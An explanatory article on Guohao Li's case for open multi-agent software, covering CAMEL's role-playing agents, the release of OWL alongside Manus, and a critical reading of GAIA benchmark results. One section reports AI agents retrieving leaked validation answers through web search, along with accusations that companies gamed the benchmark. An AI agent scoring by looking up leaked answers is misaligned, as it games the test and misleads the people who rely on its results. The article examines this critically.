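# Guohao Li's case for open-source AI agents and the release of OWL after Manus

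## Li's argument for open agent infrastructure before March 2025

Guohao Li is a computer scientist who founded CAMEL-AI, an open-source community that builds software for teams of AI agents, and Eigent AI, a company that builds on the same software. Since 2023 he has argued publicly that advanced AI will consist of many agents working together, and that the software for building such teams should be open. These two claims are less closely connected than they look. In March 2025 CAMEL-AI publicly tested the second by releasing OWL, an open agent system, as an alternative to Manus, a closed one released the same month. Li had set out most of his reasoning by then.

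Li earned his doctorate under Bernard Ghanem at the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, then worked as a postdoctoral researcher with Philip Torr at Oxford. The episode notes to the talktank's *Finding the scaling laws of agent*, a podcast interview by a student entrepreneurs' society at the London School of Economics, also list research internships at Intel and Kumo AI and a visit to ETH Zurich. He had already worked on one open-source research project, DeepGCNs, on neural networks that process graphs. According to the CAMEL-AI community's team page, *We are Finding the Scaling Laws of Agents*, he is now founder and chief executive of both CAMEL-AI and Eigent AI, and Ghanem and Torr advise CAMEL-AI.

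### Agents, frameworks and two kinds of openness

A language model on its own turns text into more text. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to take actions and complete a task. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles divide a task and exchange messages. Researchers were designing such systems long before ChatGPT. According to IEEE SMC (2025), an engineering society for systems and cybernetics, the older field of multi-agent research supplies structure and coordination, and language models add flexible communication and general knowledge.

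An agent framework is the software around a model that handles planning, tools, memory and communication between agents. Developers can open the framework, the model or both. A framework is open source when its developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and redistribute it. A model has open weights when its developer lets people download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it on their own machines. An open framework can still send every request to a closed model on a company's servers, as Li's first framework did.

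### How CAMEL works

Li, Hammoud and colleagues released the paper *CAMEL* in March 2023 and presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year. Chat models handled complex tasks well only while a person kept steering them, and people who do not know the field often cannot write the prompts needed to steer well. Li and his colleagues asked whether a second model could do the steering.

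Their example is someone who wants a bot that trades shares. This person supplies only the idea and two roles, a Python programmer and a stock trader. A first agent, the task specifier, turns the idea into a specific task, building a bot that monitors social media for positive and negative comments about a stock and trades on the result. Two more agents then take the roles. The trader, which the paper calls the AI user, plans the work and gives instructions, and the programmer, the AI assistant, carries them out. The AI user first tells the assistant to install the necessary Python libraries, and the assistant responds with installation commands for three of them, which cover access to Twitter, sentiment analysis and Yahoo's financial data. The AI user then tells it to import those libraries, and the assistant supplies the code. They continue one instruction at a time until the AI user marks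 the task as complete.

The paper also expresses the loop in symbols. Mₜ is the history of instruction and solution pairs up to step t. The AI user U uses that history to produce the next instruction, Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ). The assistant A uses the history and the new instruction to produce a solution, Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁). The new pair is added to the history and the loop repeats. Because each step feeds the whole history back in, the total amount of text processed grows with the square of the conversation's length.

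In a technique that Li and colleagues call inception prompting, humans write prompts only before the conversation begins. These opening messages assign each agent its role, repeat the task and forbid the agents to swap roles. The AI user must give one instruction at a time in a fixed format. The assistant must respond with a specific solution and then ask for the next request, and it must decline anything it cannot do for physical, moral or legal reasons.

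Most of these rules address problems from early trials. The assistant would start issuing instructions, repeat what it had just received, or promise to do something and then not do it. Some pairs thanked each other and said goodbye over and over. The authors therefore also made conversations end if the AI user gives no instruction for three rounds, if the assistant starts instructing, if either agent reaches its limit on text length, or after 40 messages.

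Li and colleagues tested the method on 100 tasks from their collection of role-played conversations, comparing the two agents' solutions with single answers from gpt-3.5-turbo, the closed OpenAI model that both agents also ran on. In 453 blind judgments, people preferred the agents' solution 76.3% of the time and the single answer 10.4% of the time, and called the rest a draw. GPT-4, used as a judge, chose the agents' solution on 73% of the same tasks and on 76% of 100 programming tasks.

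The margin is wide, but it is weak evidence for multi-agent systems as such. The agents could exchange up to 40 messages, while the lone model answered once. GPT-4, a stronger model, also condensed each of the agents' conversations into the text the judges read, and the paper describes no such editing of the single answers. A fairer comparison would have given one agent the same number of model calls and the same GPT-4 editing. The experiment does show that two copies of a 2023 chat model, given careful opening prompts, could keep working on a task without human intervention and get a better result than one quick attempt.

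### From role-playing to scaling laws

Li soon made a much larger claim for this method in *Building AI Society with Agents*, a slide deck from after the paper's acceptance at NeurIPS. He cited Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer whose book *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a mind as a society of simple, mindless processes. Minsky wrote that intelligence "stems from our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle." Li then traced the idea of an agent from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, to language models. He listed communication, learning and embodiment as things that language-model agents still lacked, and said Minsky had already pointed to many of them. He called new abilities emerging from models "the past" and new abilities emerging from agents "the future", and titled the next slide "The next scaling laws?"

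Scaling laws usually describe how a language model's measured prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, training data and computing power. Developers can use them to forecast what a larger model will achieve before paying to train it. Li hypothesizes that something similar holds for agents.

By October 2024 the question had become the community's mission. In an unsigned post, CAMEL-AI (2024) declared that if artificial general intelligence exists, "it must be a multi-agent system", and gave five reasons for working on such systems. The first is Minsky's point about diversity. Second, dividing a large problem among agents makes each part simpler. Third, human society is a multi-agent system, so copying its structure borrows something that already works. Fourth, in many real problems, information is scattered among several parties, none of whom sees all of it.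 Fifth, a team of agents can apply more computation to a question in an orderly way, by sharing the work or searching in parallel.

These are respectable reasons to expect teams of agents to be useful, but they do not justify the word "must". Minsky's agents are mindless parts inside one mind, whereas each of CAMEL's is a complete language model, and in the 2023 experiments both were the same model with different instructions. Minsky's claim does not support adding more networks if the varied machinery inside one large network already counts as a society. If it does not count, someone still has to show that copies of one model in different roles supply the diversity Minsky had in mind. The last of the five reasons seems the most solid but also the most modest, because a single agent can use extra computation too, and the question becomes which arrangement uses it better.

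The hypothesis has three dimensions. The first is the number of agents, for which CAMEL-AI pointed to the CAMEL framework. The second is the environments in which agents act, for which the community had built CRAB, a benchmark that tests agents across different settings. The third was originally memory, or structured stores of knowledge that agents could share. In a later, undated version of the post, CAMEL-AI replaced memory with the broader idea of evolution, in which agents improve by interacting with environments or by building up memories. This change added reinforcement learning to the hypothesis, and with it a need for many training environments.

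Neither version includes an equation or an experiment that varies one dimension while holding the others constant. The later version has a coloured surface plot with the three dimensions as its axes and intelligence running from low to high, but the plot is an illustration and shows no measured data. "Scaling laws of agents" is therefore best read as the name of a research programme. CAMEL-AI does use the word "hypothesis" and says it is far from its goal.

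### Where open source enters the argument

This reasoning does not require open code, since a closed company can also run a thousand agents, give them varied roles and train them in private environments. CAMEL-AI began its mission post by welcoming the news that OpenAI was forming a multi-agent team, and did not mention open source in the post. In Li's slides the term appears at the end, where he describes CAMEL-AI as an open-source research organisation and invites people to join.

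Li's best-developed argument for openness is its value to research. Li and colleagues counted the release of their library among the paper's four contributions. They published the agents, the prompts, the tools for generating and analysing data, and the conversations, including a set that simulates malicious uses of autonomous agents. They hoped the library would serve work on cooperative AI, game theory, AI ethics and alignment. Openness also matters for testing the scaling hypothesis. A scaling law is credible only if other people can vary the number of agents or the environments and get the same curve, and they cannot do that with a system they are unable to inspect. However, a closed laboratory could still be the first to profit if the hypothesis proves true.

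Li listed two outside models, MosaicML's MPT-30B-Chat and Nous-Hermes-13b, among those trained on the CAMEL data the group released. The data were easy to produce in bulk because pairing 50 assistant roles with 50 user roles, with ten tasks for each pair, gave 25,000 conversations.

Another argument for open infrastructure is that it helps build a community. CAMEL-AI wrote in 2024 that persuading talented people to join a project with no guaranteed future was perhaps the hardest part. Open code lets people try the project and contribute before they commit to anything, which presumably helps a small group that competes with rich laboratories for the same researchers. According to the README, the introductory page of CAMEL's code repository, the collective now has more than 100 researchers and offers weekly meetings, hackathons and paid "bounty" tasks.

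In his interview with the talktank, Li discussed open versus closed source from a business perspective, and the balance between research and commercialisation. CAMEL carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone, including competitors, to build commercial products on the code. The README lists Eigent, Li's company, among the things built with CAMEL, and the project's contact address belongs to Eigent. Li's company benefits when outsiders improve the framework, so he has a commercial interest in his argument, though that does not make it wrong.

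These arguments concern the framework. Li was more accommodating about models, at least in practice. The 2023 experiments depended on gpt-3.5-turbo, and the first tutorial in the current CAMEL README still uses an OpenAI key and GPT-4o. An older CAMEL README offers a choice of more than 20 model platforms, including OpenAI's commercial models, the open-weight Llama 3, and Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Users who choose OpenAI's models run open agents on a closed model, which OpenAI can reprice or withdraw.

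Depending on closed models made sense in 2023 because they could perform far better than small open ones. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, on conversations between their AI agents. The training raised the share of HumanEval programming problems it solved on the first attempt from 10.5% to 14.0%, while the closed gpt-3.5-turbo solved 69.4%.

### The dispute with AutoGen

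CAMEL-AI has long claimed that CAMEL came first. Li wrote "The first" on a slide listing it with similar projects, while CAMEL-AI more cautiously called it the first multi-agent framework based on ChatGPT "to our knowledge". The claim became a grievance after Microsoft Research and university collaborators published a rival framework, AutoGen, in August 2023. According to the talktank, AutoGen cited CAMEL's early work without giving the team enough credit, and CAMEL was almost half a year ahead of Microsoft. The episode notes are undated but place the quarrel in the previous year. If the quarrel began when the AutoGen paper came out, the interview dates from 2024.

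Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) cited CAMEL in *AutoGen*. In the main text they referred to "contemporaneous exploration of multi-agent approaches" and left the details to an appendix. There they credited CAMEL with showing how role-playing lets chat agents cooperate. Of the four earlier systems they compared, they classed only CAMEL as general infrastructure like their own. But they said it had no built-in tool use and that its agents could talk only in a fixed pattern.

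Both sides are partly right about the dates. The two papers appeared roughly five months apart, which fits the podcast's "almost half a year". But Wang (2024), one of AutoGen's developers, told a Microsoft forum that the team first built it inside FLAML, an existing open-source project, and gave it its own repository only in October 2023. According to the AG2 repository, which continues AutoGen, AutoGen was created inside FLAML on 29 March 2023, the same month in which CAMEL began. "Contemporaneous" is therefore a fair description of the code, though it slightly understates the gap between the papers. BabyAGI, a task-management program from the same year, complicates any claim to be first. Wu and colleagues also counted it as a multi-agent system, and CAMEL credits two of its modules to the Yohei Nakajima design that BabyAGI came from.

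AutoGen was also open source, so the dispute was between two open-source projects. An open licence governs how people copy code, but it does not require them to give prominent credit for an idea. Such credit is much of what an academic group gets in return for giving its software away.

The technical criticism matters more to Li's larger argument than the question of who came first. Wu and colleagues reported that CAMEL failed on most problems they tried, mainly because its agents could not run tools or code, and concluded that conversation with simple role-playing is not enough. In AutoGen's basic setup, one agent writes code and another runs it and returns the result. This setup solved 69.48% of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, while GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. Wu and colleagues tried CAMEL only in preliminary tests and gave no comparable score for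 it, so how far it trailed AutoGen is unknown. Li's group was already moving toward agents that use tools. Li included an "Embodied / Tool Agent" when he presented CAMEL, and the first agent that a newcomer builds from the current CAMEL README searches the web.

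## The launch of Manus and the release of OWL, March 2025

OWL gave CAMEL's pair of role-playing agents the tools that Wu and colleagues had found missing in 2023. The agents could now search the web, operate a browser, read files and run code. CAMEL-AI published OWL on 7 March 2025, the same month a Chinese start-up launched Manus, a closed agent for similar work. Two weeks later CAMEL-AI was promoting OWL as the open answer to Manus. Most of the evidence about those weeks comes from CAMEL-AI's own documents. There is little independent reporting from March 2025 and little record of what Li said at the time.

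### Manus by invitation

Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, it recast Manus as a Singaporean business. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) described Manus as a platform that carries out tasks for its users autonomously, such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Meta bought Manus at the end of 2025 and named market research, coding and data analysis as tasks Manus could do. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compared its abilities with those of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for searching the web and writing up the findings.

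In March 2025, people needed an invitation to try Manus, and its code was not open source, according to CAMEL-AI's *What’s Inside the Best Open-Source General AI Agent?* (2025). Outsiders therefore could not run their own copy or read the code to see how Manus divided a task.

Manus may have run on a model its team did not train. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) recalled that the team first had to choose between training a model on open-source foundations and building on frontier models, the most capable ones available. Ji called the slow feedback from repeated training "a deal-breaker" for fast-moving products, which suggests that the team built on existing models. If so, Manus's own contribution was largely the software around the model, and OWL provided an open-source version of that kind of software.

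### OWL's first two weeks

According to the log in CAMEL-AI's *OWL* (2025), the README of OWL's code repository, the system ranked first among open-source frameworks on the GAIA benchmark on 3 March, and CAMEL-AI released the code on 7 March. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, files and several steps, each with one short answer. Manus launched no earlier than 1 March, so CAMEL-AI can hardly have designed, built and tested OWL in response. Manus could still have influenced when CAMEL-AI released the code and how it presented the project.

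CAMEL-AI gave a different impression in its post of 21 March. After describing the excitement over Manus and the limits on access, it wrote, "We wanted to change that. So we did." It promised a system with no paywalls or invite codes, and near the end it used the slogan "They promised the future of AI agents, We open-sourced it."

The community's own site attributes the post to the "CAMEL-AI Team", not to Li, and CAMEL-AI's page on DEV Community, a site for programmers, credits it to a contributor called Nomadev. Li's part in the work is better documented than anything he said about the launch. *OWL*, the research paper that followed in May (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), credits him and Mengkang Hu with leading the project's overall direction. Hu and Yuhang Zhou wrote the code base, Wendong Fan led the maintenance of the public version, and Li's company Eigent AI funded the work.

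The first version of OWL was fairly rough. CAMEL-AI added a web interface on 9 March, and on 11 March it added tools for writing files, running terminal commands and using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. On 15 March it announced a reworked interface and changes to how the agents ran. It also added the Chinese search engines Bocha and Baidu within ten days of opening the code, presumably because it had or expected users in China.

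The main evidence of OWL's reception is CAMEL-AI's claim that the project gained more than 11,200 stars in five days on GitHub, the code-hosting site where users star projects to bookmark them publicly. If the count began when the code opened, OWL reached that total around 12 March. The stars show that OWL got a great deal of attention from developers, but people can star a project without installing or using it. Some users did run OWL and got lower benchmark results than the published ones. CAMEL-AI addressed this in the README, writing that, according to user feedback, websites blocking the agents were among the most common causes.

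### Following a request through OWL

Users had to install OWL first. The surviving instructions date from after May 2025, but the process is unlikely to have been simpler in March. Users needed either the programming language Python, a copy of the repository and the libraries it relies on, or Docker, which runs software in a ready-made package. They also needed API keys, the codes that identify a customer's account when a program calls an online service. A minimal example required only a key for a language model, while the full set of tools required several. Users then wrote the task into a short script and ran it. The program returned an answer, the agents' conversation and a count of tokens, the units of text by which model companies usually charge.

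The March system used two agents. They kept the 2023 roles of AI user and AI assistant, but the assistant now had tools. The README links the March score to role-playing, and Hu and colleagues list the same score for a role-playing pair. A language model classified tasks, assigning those heavy in reasoning or code to o3-mini and the rest to GPT-4o. Both are closed OpenAI models.

The tools covered web search, browser control, Python code, images, audio, video, and the reading of Word, Excel, PDF and PowerPoint files. Several of them call a separate model. For example, when the assistant calls the image tool, the tool sends the picture to a model that can interpret images and returns a written description.

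One of the GAIA questions that Hu and colleagues use as an example comes with a zip archive and asks how many applicants for the job in a PDF are missing exactly one qualification. In the March design, the AI user would have broken up the problem as it went along, telling the assistant to unpack the archive, waiting for the result, asking for the requirements listed in the PDF, and continuing until the assistant had counted the applicants. This sequence is reconstructed from the design, not taken from a recorded run.

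Hu and colleagues did publish extracts from a run of the same question on their later system, Workforce. Workforce has a planner, a coordinator and three specialised workers, one for the web, one for documents, and one for reasoning and code.

1. The planner split the question into four subtasks before any other work began: unpack the archive, read the job requirements, write code to check the applicants, and report the count.
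2. The coordinator read the descriptions of the workers and gave the unpacking to the document worker, which found a job listing and a spreadsheet.
3. The document worker read the listing, an advertisement for a biologist, and extracted seven requirements, among them a master's degree, three publications and a second language. The spreadsheet held 50 applicants.
4. The coding worker wrote a program that checked every applicant against the requirements. It found 17 who were missing exactly one.

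If a worker judges that its subtask has failed, it posts the reason and the planner writes a new plan, up to twice by default. Workers pass on only their final results, so a later worker does not have to read every web page that an earlier one opened. Workforce thus avoids much of the text that a role-playing pair has to reprocess at each step, but it does so by removing direct messages between agents. This makes the later system less like the agent conversations Li began with.

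CAMEL-AI had announced a module with a coordinator, a task planner and workers in *We have added the Workforce module* (2024), four months before the Manus launch. But it did not publish an initial version of the code for repeating Workforce's GAIA experiment until 18 May 2025, and the paper followed on 27 May. OWL stands for Optimized Workforce Learning, which Hu and colleagues describe in that paper as a way of training the planner. People who downloaded OWL in the week of its release got two agents in conversation and no trained planner.

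### What was open

CAMEL-AI published OWL's code, including the prompts that set up the agents, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also covers CAMEL. It also published the modified copy of CAMEL it had used to run the benchmark, in a separate branch of the repository. According to the README, this copy had more stable tools than the standard installation. The standard installation was therefore somewhat different from the program that had earned the ranking.

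In March, OWL had no weights or training data of its own to release, because its agents ran on models that other companies had trained. For the May paper, Hu and colleagues trained a planner from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and announced that they were releasing all code, models and data. The README's log up to 27 May lists the experiment code and the paper but not yet the weights or the data. In the experiment, the trained planner still gave its subtasks to workers that ran on GPT-4o.

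CAMEL-AI was more optimistic about using OWL without closed models in its March post than in the README. In the post, it listed Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek among the supported models and told readers they could run OWL on their own machines with "no cloud needed". In the README, it "strongly" recommended OpenAI's models and warned that others might perform significantly worse on complex tasks, especially those that need images or tools.

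Changing the main model alone would not have made the system fully local. In the configuration that Hu and colleagues describe, the browser tool used GPT-4o to act and o3-mini to plan its route through a site. The audio tool used two OpenAI models, and the video tool used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A user would also have had to replace these models or give up the tools that relied on them. The promise of "no fees" applied only to OWL itself, because people who followed CAMEL-AI's advice on models had to pay OpenAI for every request.

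### An alternative in what sense

CAMEL-AI called OWL an "open-source alternative that anyone can build with". It did not claim that OWL was as capable as Manus, and it did not compare the two on any task in its post. OWL ranked first on GAIA only among open-source systems, so the ranking did not include Manus.

The claim of similar function is stronger. Both systems took a request in ordinary language, browsed the web, worked through several steps and returned a result with little supervision. But Manus was a finished service that ran on its maker's computers, while OWL was software for people who could install Python libraries and manage API keys. OWL was a substitute for Manus, and in some ways a better one, for developers who wanted to study or modify an agent, but it would have been much less useful to an office worker without an invitation to Manus.

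OWL was one of several agents with public code. In February, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, had released Open Deep Research, an open counterpart to OpenAI's agent. Liang, Xiang and colleagues, who contributed to another open-source multi-agent project called MetaGPT, responded directly to Manus with *OpenManus*. They advertised an agent that needed no invite code and said their team had launched a prototype within three hours. They released it under the permissive MIT licence, and their sample configuration also used GPT-4o. They called it a simple implementation and labelled its multi-agent mode unstable, whereas OWL used two agents from the start and came with a benchmark score.

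A small team could apparently assemble a basic agent of this kind in three hours from public tools and a strong commercial model. This supports Li's view that the software around a model can be built in the open. The short build time also suggests that much of the agent's ability came from the model, which neither project had opened.

The later history of Manus is a better argument for an open alternative than the one CAMEL-AI gave in March 2025. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) covers the end of the company's sale to Meta. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and ordered the two companies to undo it. In August Manus told its users that it would delete the data some of them had generated since the sale, though they could back it up and restore it afterwards. Those affected would also lose access to their accounts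 for about two days. A change of ownership at CAMEL-AI could not have deleted files from the computer of someone running OWL, although OpenAI could still have withdrawn the model OWL called.

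## What the GAIA results showed

CAMEL-AI's main evidence for OWL's quality was its first place among open-source frameworks on GAIA, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart the systems scored. Scores published later for OWL range from 53% to 70%. At 53%, it would be behind its main open rival, and at 70%, it would be ahead of OpenAI's research agent.

### How GAIA works

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote the 466 questions in *GAIA* to be simple, if tedious, for people and hard for AI systems. All are in English, and some come with a file such as an image or a spreadsheet. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. Each answer is a number, a few words or a short list. A program compares the agent's answer with the stored one,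 ignoring small differences in formatting, and gives no partial credit.

One published Level 3 question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, in which two astronauts are visible, one much smaller than the other. It asks which member of the smaller astronaut's NASA group had spent the least time in space by August 2023, excluding anyone who never flew, and for how many minutes. An agent has to find the picture, identify the smaller astronaut and list the members of that astronaut's group. It must then look up each member's total time in space and convert the smallest nonzero total to minutes. The answer is "White; 5876", or four days, one hour and 56 minutes. The question also asks for a comma in the thousands, which the published answer lacks, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly is marked correct only if the scoring program ignores the comma.

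Small error rates compound over long chains like this one. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), a study of the business agent Leni by the company that makes it, gives the example of an agent that is 95% reliable at each step and so completes a ten-step task correctly only about 60% of the time.

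In 2023, the human annotators who had checked GAIA's questions for ambiguity answered 92% of them correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. Mialon and colleagues chose the plugins by hand for each question, but GPT-4 still solved none at Level 3. They also warned that full automation could leave most of the gains with whoever owns the technology, and called this risk "a grounded argument in favour of open-source".

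### The field OWL entered

OWL's strongest open competitor was probably Open Deep Research, which Hugging Face built in about a day, after OpenAI launched Deep Research. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) reports a score of 55.15% on the public validation questions (91 of 165 correct), up from about 46% for Magentic-One, an earlier open system from Microsoft.

Closed systems had already scored higher than OWL on GAIA. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reported 67.36% for its agent and 63.64% for the previous best system. OWL could rank first among open frameworks without beating either score.

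The open-source category was also loosely defined. *AutoAgent* (2025), a paper on another open framework from the month before OWL's release, classed five GAIA systems as open-source and six as closed, and claimed its own system was well ahead of the five open ones. But AutoAgent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, by default, and Open Deep Research ran on OpenAI's closed o1. OWL therefore ranked first among open frameworks that ran mostly on closed models.

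The best outside test of OWL came that August, in a study from the phone maker OPPO called *Efficient Agents* (Ningning Wang, Xavier Hu and colleagues, 2025). In its survey of earlier work, *Efficient Agents* lists OWL at 69.7%, without giving the models or the number of attempts. That figure probably belongs to the later Workforce version. When the OPPO team ran OWL themselves, with one attempt per question, it scored 53.33%. They got the same score from Smolagents, Hugging Face's agent library.

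If the 69.7% also comes from the validation set, the two OWL figures are 115 and 88 correct answers out of 165. A gap of 27 questions is too large to attribute to chance. The OPPO team may have used another version of OWL or a weaker model, and blocked websites could also have lowered the score. Whatever the cause, someone who downloaded OWL could not count on getting the advertised score.

In the OPPO test, OWL cost $0.40 a question and Smolagents cost $3.10, even though OWL used more tokens, 189,000 a question against 146,000. That is about $2 per million tokens for OWL and $21 for Smolagents, so the two almost certainly ran on differently priced models. The comparison is therefore of little use in judging which framework is more economical.

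### How large a lead has to be

A score on 165 questions estimates how an agent would do on all questions of that kind. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the score's standard error, which for a single run is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of questions. For Open Deep Research, which scored 55.15%, this is √(0.5515 × 0.4485/165), or about 3.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 7.6 points either way, so the score is compatible with a true ability between 48% and 63%.

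The margin of error on the difference between two such scores is larger, about 10.7 points, because both scores are uncertain. By this test, a rival would have needed about 109 correct answers, 18 more than Open Deep Research, to rule out chance as the explanation for its lead. A score of 69.7% would be high enough.

Because both agents answer the same questions, a more sensitive test can compare them using only the questions that exactly one of them solved. If the first agent alone solved *a* questions and the second alone solved *b*, the test statistic is (|a − b| − 1)²/(a + b), which must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A lead of five questions, or three percentage points on this benchmark, can never reach that threshold. The statistic is largest when the leading agent solves everything its rival solves and five more, and even then it is only 4²/5 = 3.2.

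An agent's results also vary from one run to the next. The makers of Leni ran it on all 53 Level 1 validation questions four times without major faults and got 44, 43, 43 and 43 right. Even between the two closest runs, five questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Weaker agents on harder questions are much less consistent. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on every Level 3 question, and it averaged 6.6%. About 70% of the variation in its results came from differences between runs on the same question, and the rest came from some questions being harder than others. The March version of OWL relied partly on GPT-4o, but it also had more tools and a second model.

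### Manus's score

Steel.dev's *GAIA*, a table of published results, lists Manus at 86.5%, which is probably not its overall score. Dastidar combined the scores that Manus had reported for each level and got about 73.4% on the validation set. The higher figure fits Level 1 alone, where it would mean that Manus solved about 46 of the 53 easiest questions. An overall score of 73.4% would then mean that it solved about 75 of the other 112, and a drop of that size is normal on the harder levels. Steel.dev also ranks Manus in one list with systems tested on the withheld questions, so the list mixes scores from different sets of questions.

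Manus got about 121 validation questions right on the corrected figure. OWL's 69.7% implies 115, too small a difference to say which system was better. In OPPO's run, OWL got 88, far fewer than Manus. Nobody seems to have run both systems under the same conditions, and neither Manus's result nor OWL's higher one came from an independent test.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Under pass@1, an agent gets one try at each question. Under pass@3, it gets credit if any of three tries is right. This makes the agent look more useful than it is, because a user without the answer key cannot tell which of the three answers is correct. *Autogenesis* (2026), a paper on a later agent system, points out that the 87.27% often quoted for the agent Alita is a pass@3 score. OpenAI reported 67.36% for one try and 72.57% for a method that draws on 64 tries at each question. Leni's makers first advertised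 77.6%, then found that they had mixed single attempts with best-of-three results. The corrected score was 75.2%, while counting the best of all runs would have given 83.0%.

### When the answers are public

Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 questions so that developers could check their work, and withheld the other 300 for the official leaderboard. Later evaluations count 165 public questions, and most developers compared their systems on these. *Agent KB* (2025), a paper on letting agents share experience, gives two reasons for doing so. Earlier teams had reported scores on the public questions, so a new system needed a score on them to be compared with theirs. Parts of the paper's method also give the agent feedback that depends on the correct answer, which is impossible when the answers are withheld.

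OpenAI used the public validation questions too. Its agent scored 74.29%, 69.06% and 47.6% on the three levels, which average to the 67.36% it advertised when weighted by the number of validation questions at each level (53, 86 and 26).

An agent with a web browser can come across published answers while it works. In 2024 a developer noticed that Bing had indexed the page hosting the GAIA dataset and was showing some validation answers in its search results. The maintainers restricted access to the page to keep crawlers out, but copies had already spread. OpenAI found in early 2025 that the answers were "widely leaked online" and blocked several sites during its test.

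The leaks probably add a few points to a score. Dastidar's team searched 803 records of Leni's runs and found addresses of pages derived from GAIA in 25. Seven of those runs counted towards the 75.2% score, all with the right answer, and treating them as failures lowers the score to 70.9%. This correction is deliberately harsh, since most of the addresses appeared only in search results and the agent may never have opened the pages. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied three other benchmarks in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. On the worst affected, Perplexity's search agents retrieved copies of the questions with answers for about 3% of the items. When the researchers blocked the site that hosted the copies, accuracy on those items fell by about 15%. Three or four points would not explain why Manus or OpenAI did so much better than GPT-4 had in 2023, but they could easily change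 the order of systems a few questions apart.

Some observers went further and called the practice cheating. *Why Some AI Agents Are Gaming the GAIA Benchmark*, a summary republished by the site BestHub, presents a complaint by Baobao Algorithm Notes that Manus and OpenAI had reported validation results as if they were leaderboard scores. The figures offered as proof, 67.92, 67.44 and 42.31, appear in OpenAI's announcement as the previous best system's scores by level, not OpenAI's own. The complaint is right that both companies used the public validation set, but the summary contains no evidence that either copied answers.

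GAIA's maintainers eventually reached a similar view of the validation set and closed its leaderboard, saying it was "no longer informative". The official leaderboard now accepts only results on the withheld questions.

### The same framework with different models

OWL's developers released the framework as open source but mostly paid to use other developers' models, so it matters how much of a GAIA score comes from each. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton, helps separate the two. For the paper *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks under standard conditions and recorded the cost of each run. The project's *GAIA Benchmark* page includes these results for its own general-purpose framework on the 165 validation questions, with one run per row.

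| Model inside the framework | Correct answers | Score | Level 3 score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, high reasoning | 107 | 64.85% | 42.31% | $665.89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 106 | 64.24% | 57.69% | $122.49 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 96 | 58.18% | 53.85% | $73.26 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 90 | 54.55% | 46.15% | $59.39 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60 | 36.36% | 0.00% | $4.97 |

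Opus cost more than five times as much as Sonnet and got one more question right. DeepSeek V3, the only model in the table with open weights, cost about eight cents per correct answer, compared with more than six dollars for Opus, but it solved nothing at Level 3. Changing only the model changed the score by 28 points, more than the gap between the lowest-scoring open framework in early 2025 and the best closed systems.

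*Efficient Agents* contains a similar experiment that bears more directly on Li's case. When only the model changed in the OPPO team's framework, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 61.82%, GPT-4.1 scored 53.33%, and Qwen3-235B-A22B, the best open-weight model they tried, scored 27.27%. With GPT-4.1 fixed, scores ranged only from 49.09% to 59.39% as the search engines and browser changed. In this framework, a fully open agent in mid-2025 would have answered about half as many questions correctly as one using these closed models, which is consistent with the warning in OWL's README.

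The framework can matter just as much, however. The Princeton leaderboard has a second entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning, presumably run in Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, the other framework Kapoor and colleagues tested on GAIA. It scored 35.76%, with 59 correct answers instead of 106, at nearly the same cost. Some of this gap may come from faults in the setup, since Kapoor and colleagues warn that frameworks can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is. Even so, a gap of 47 questions is good evidence for part of Li's argument, that the software around the model is worth building well and that a closed model does not make up for a poor framework.

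### GAIA in 2026

Agents have since matched the human scores in the original study. The official leaderboard lists a CustomGPT.ai entry, dated 3 June 2026, that combines four models and scored 93.36% on the withheld test set. That is slightly above the 92% that Mialon and colleagues estimated for their annotators, although the leaderboard shows only each system's best run.

In April 2026, Steel.dev reported that Lemon Agent, an open-source system from Lenovo, scored 91.36% on the official leaderboard, one point below the leaders at the time. This is stronger evidence than OWL's ranking that open agent software can compete, because the answers were secret and the leaders included systems from large companies. Lemon Agent, too, ran on closed models from OpenAI and Google.

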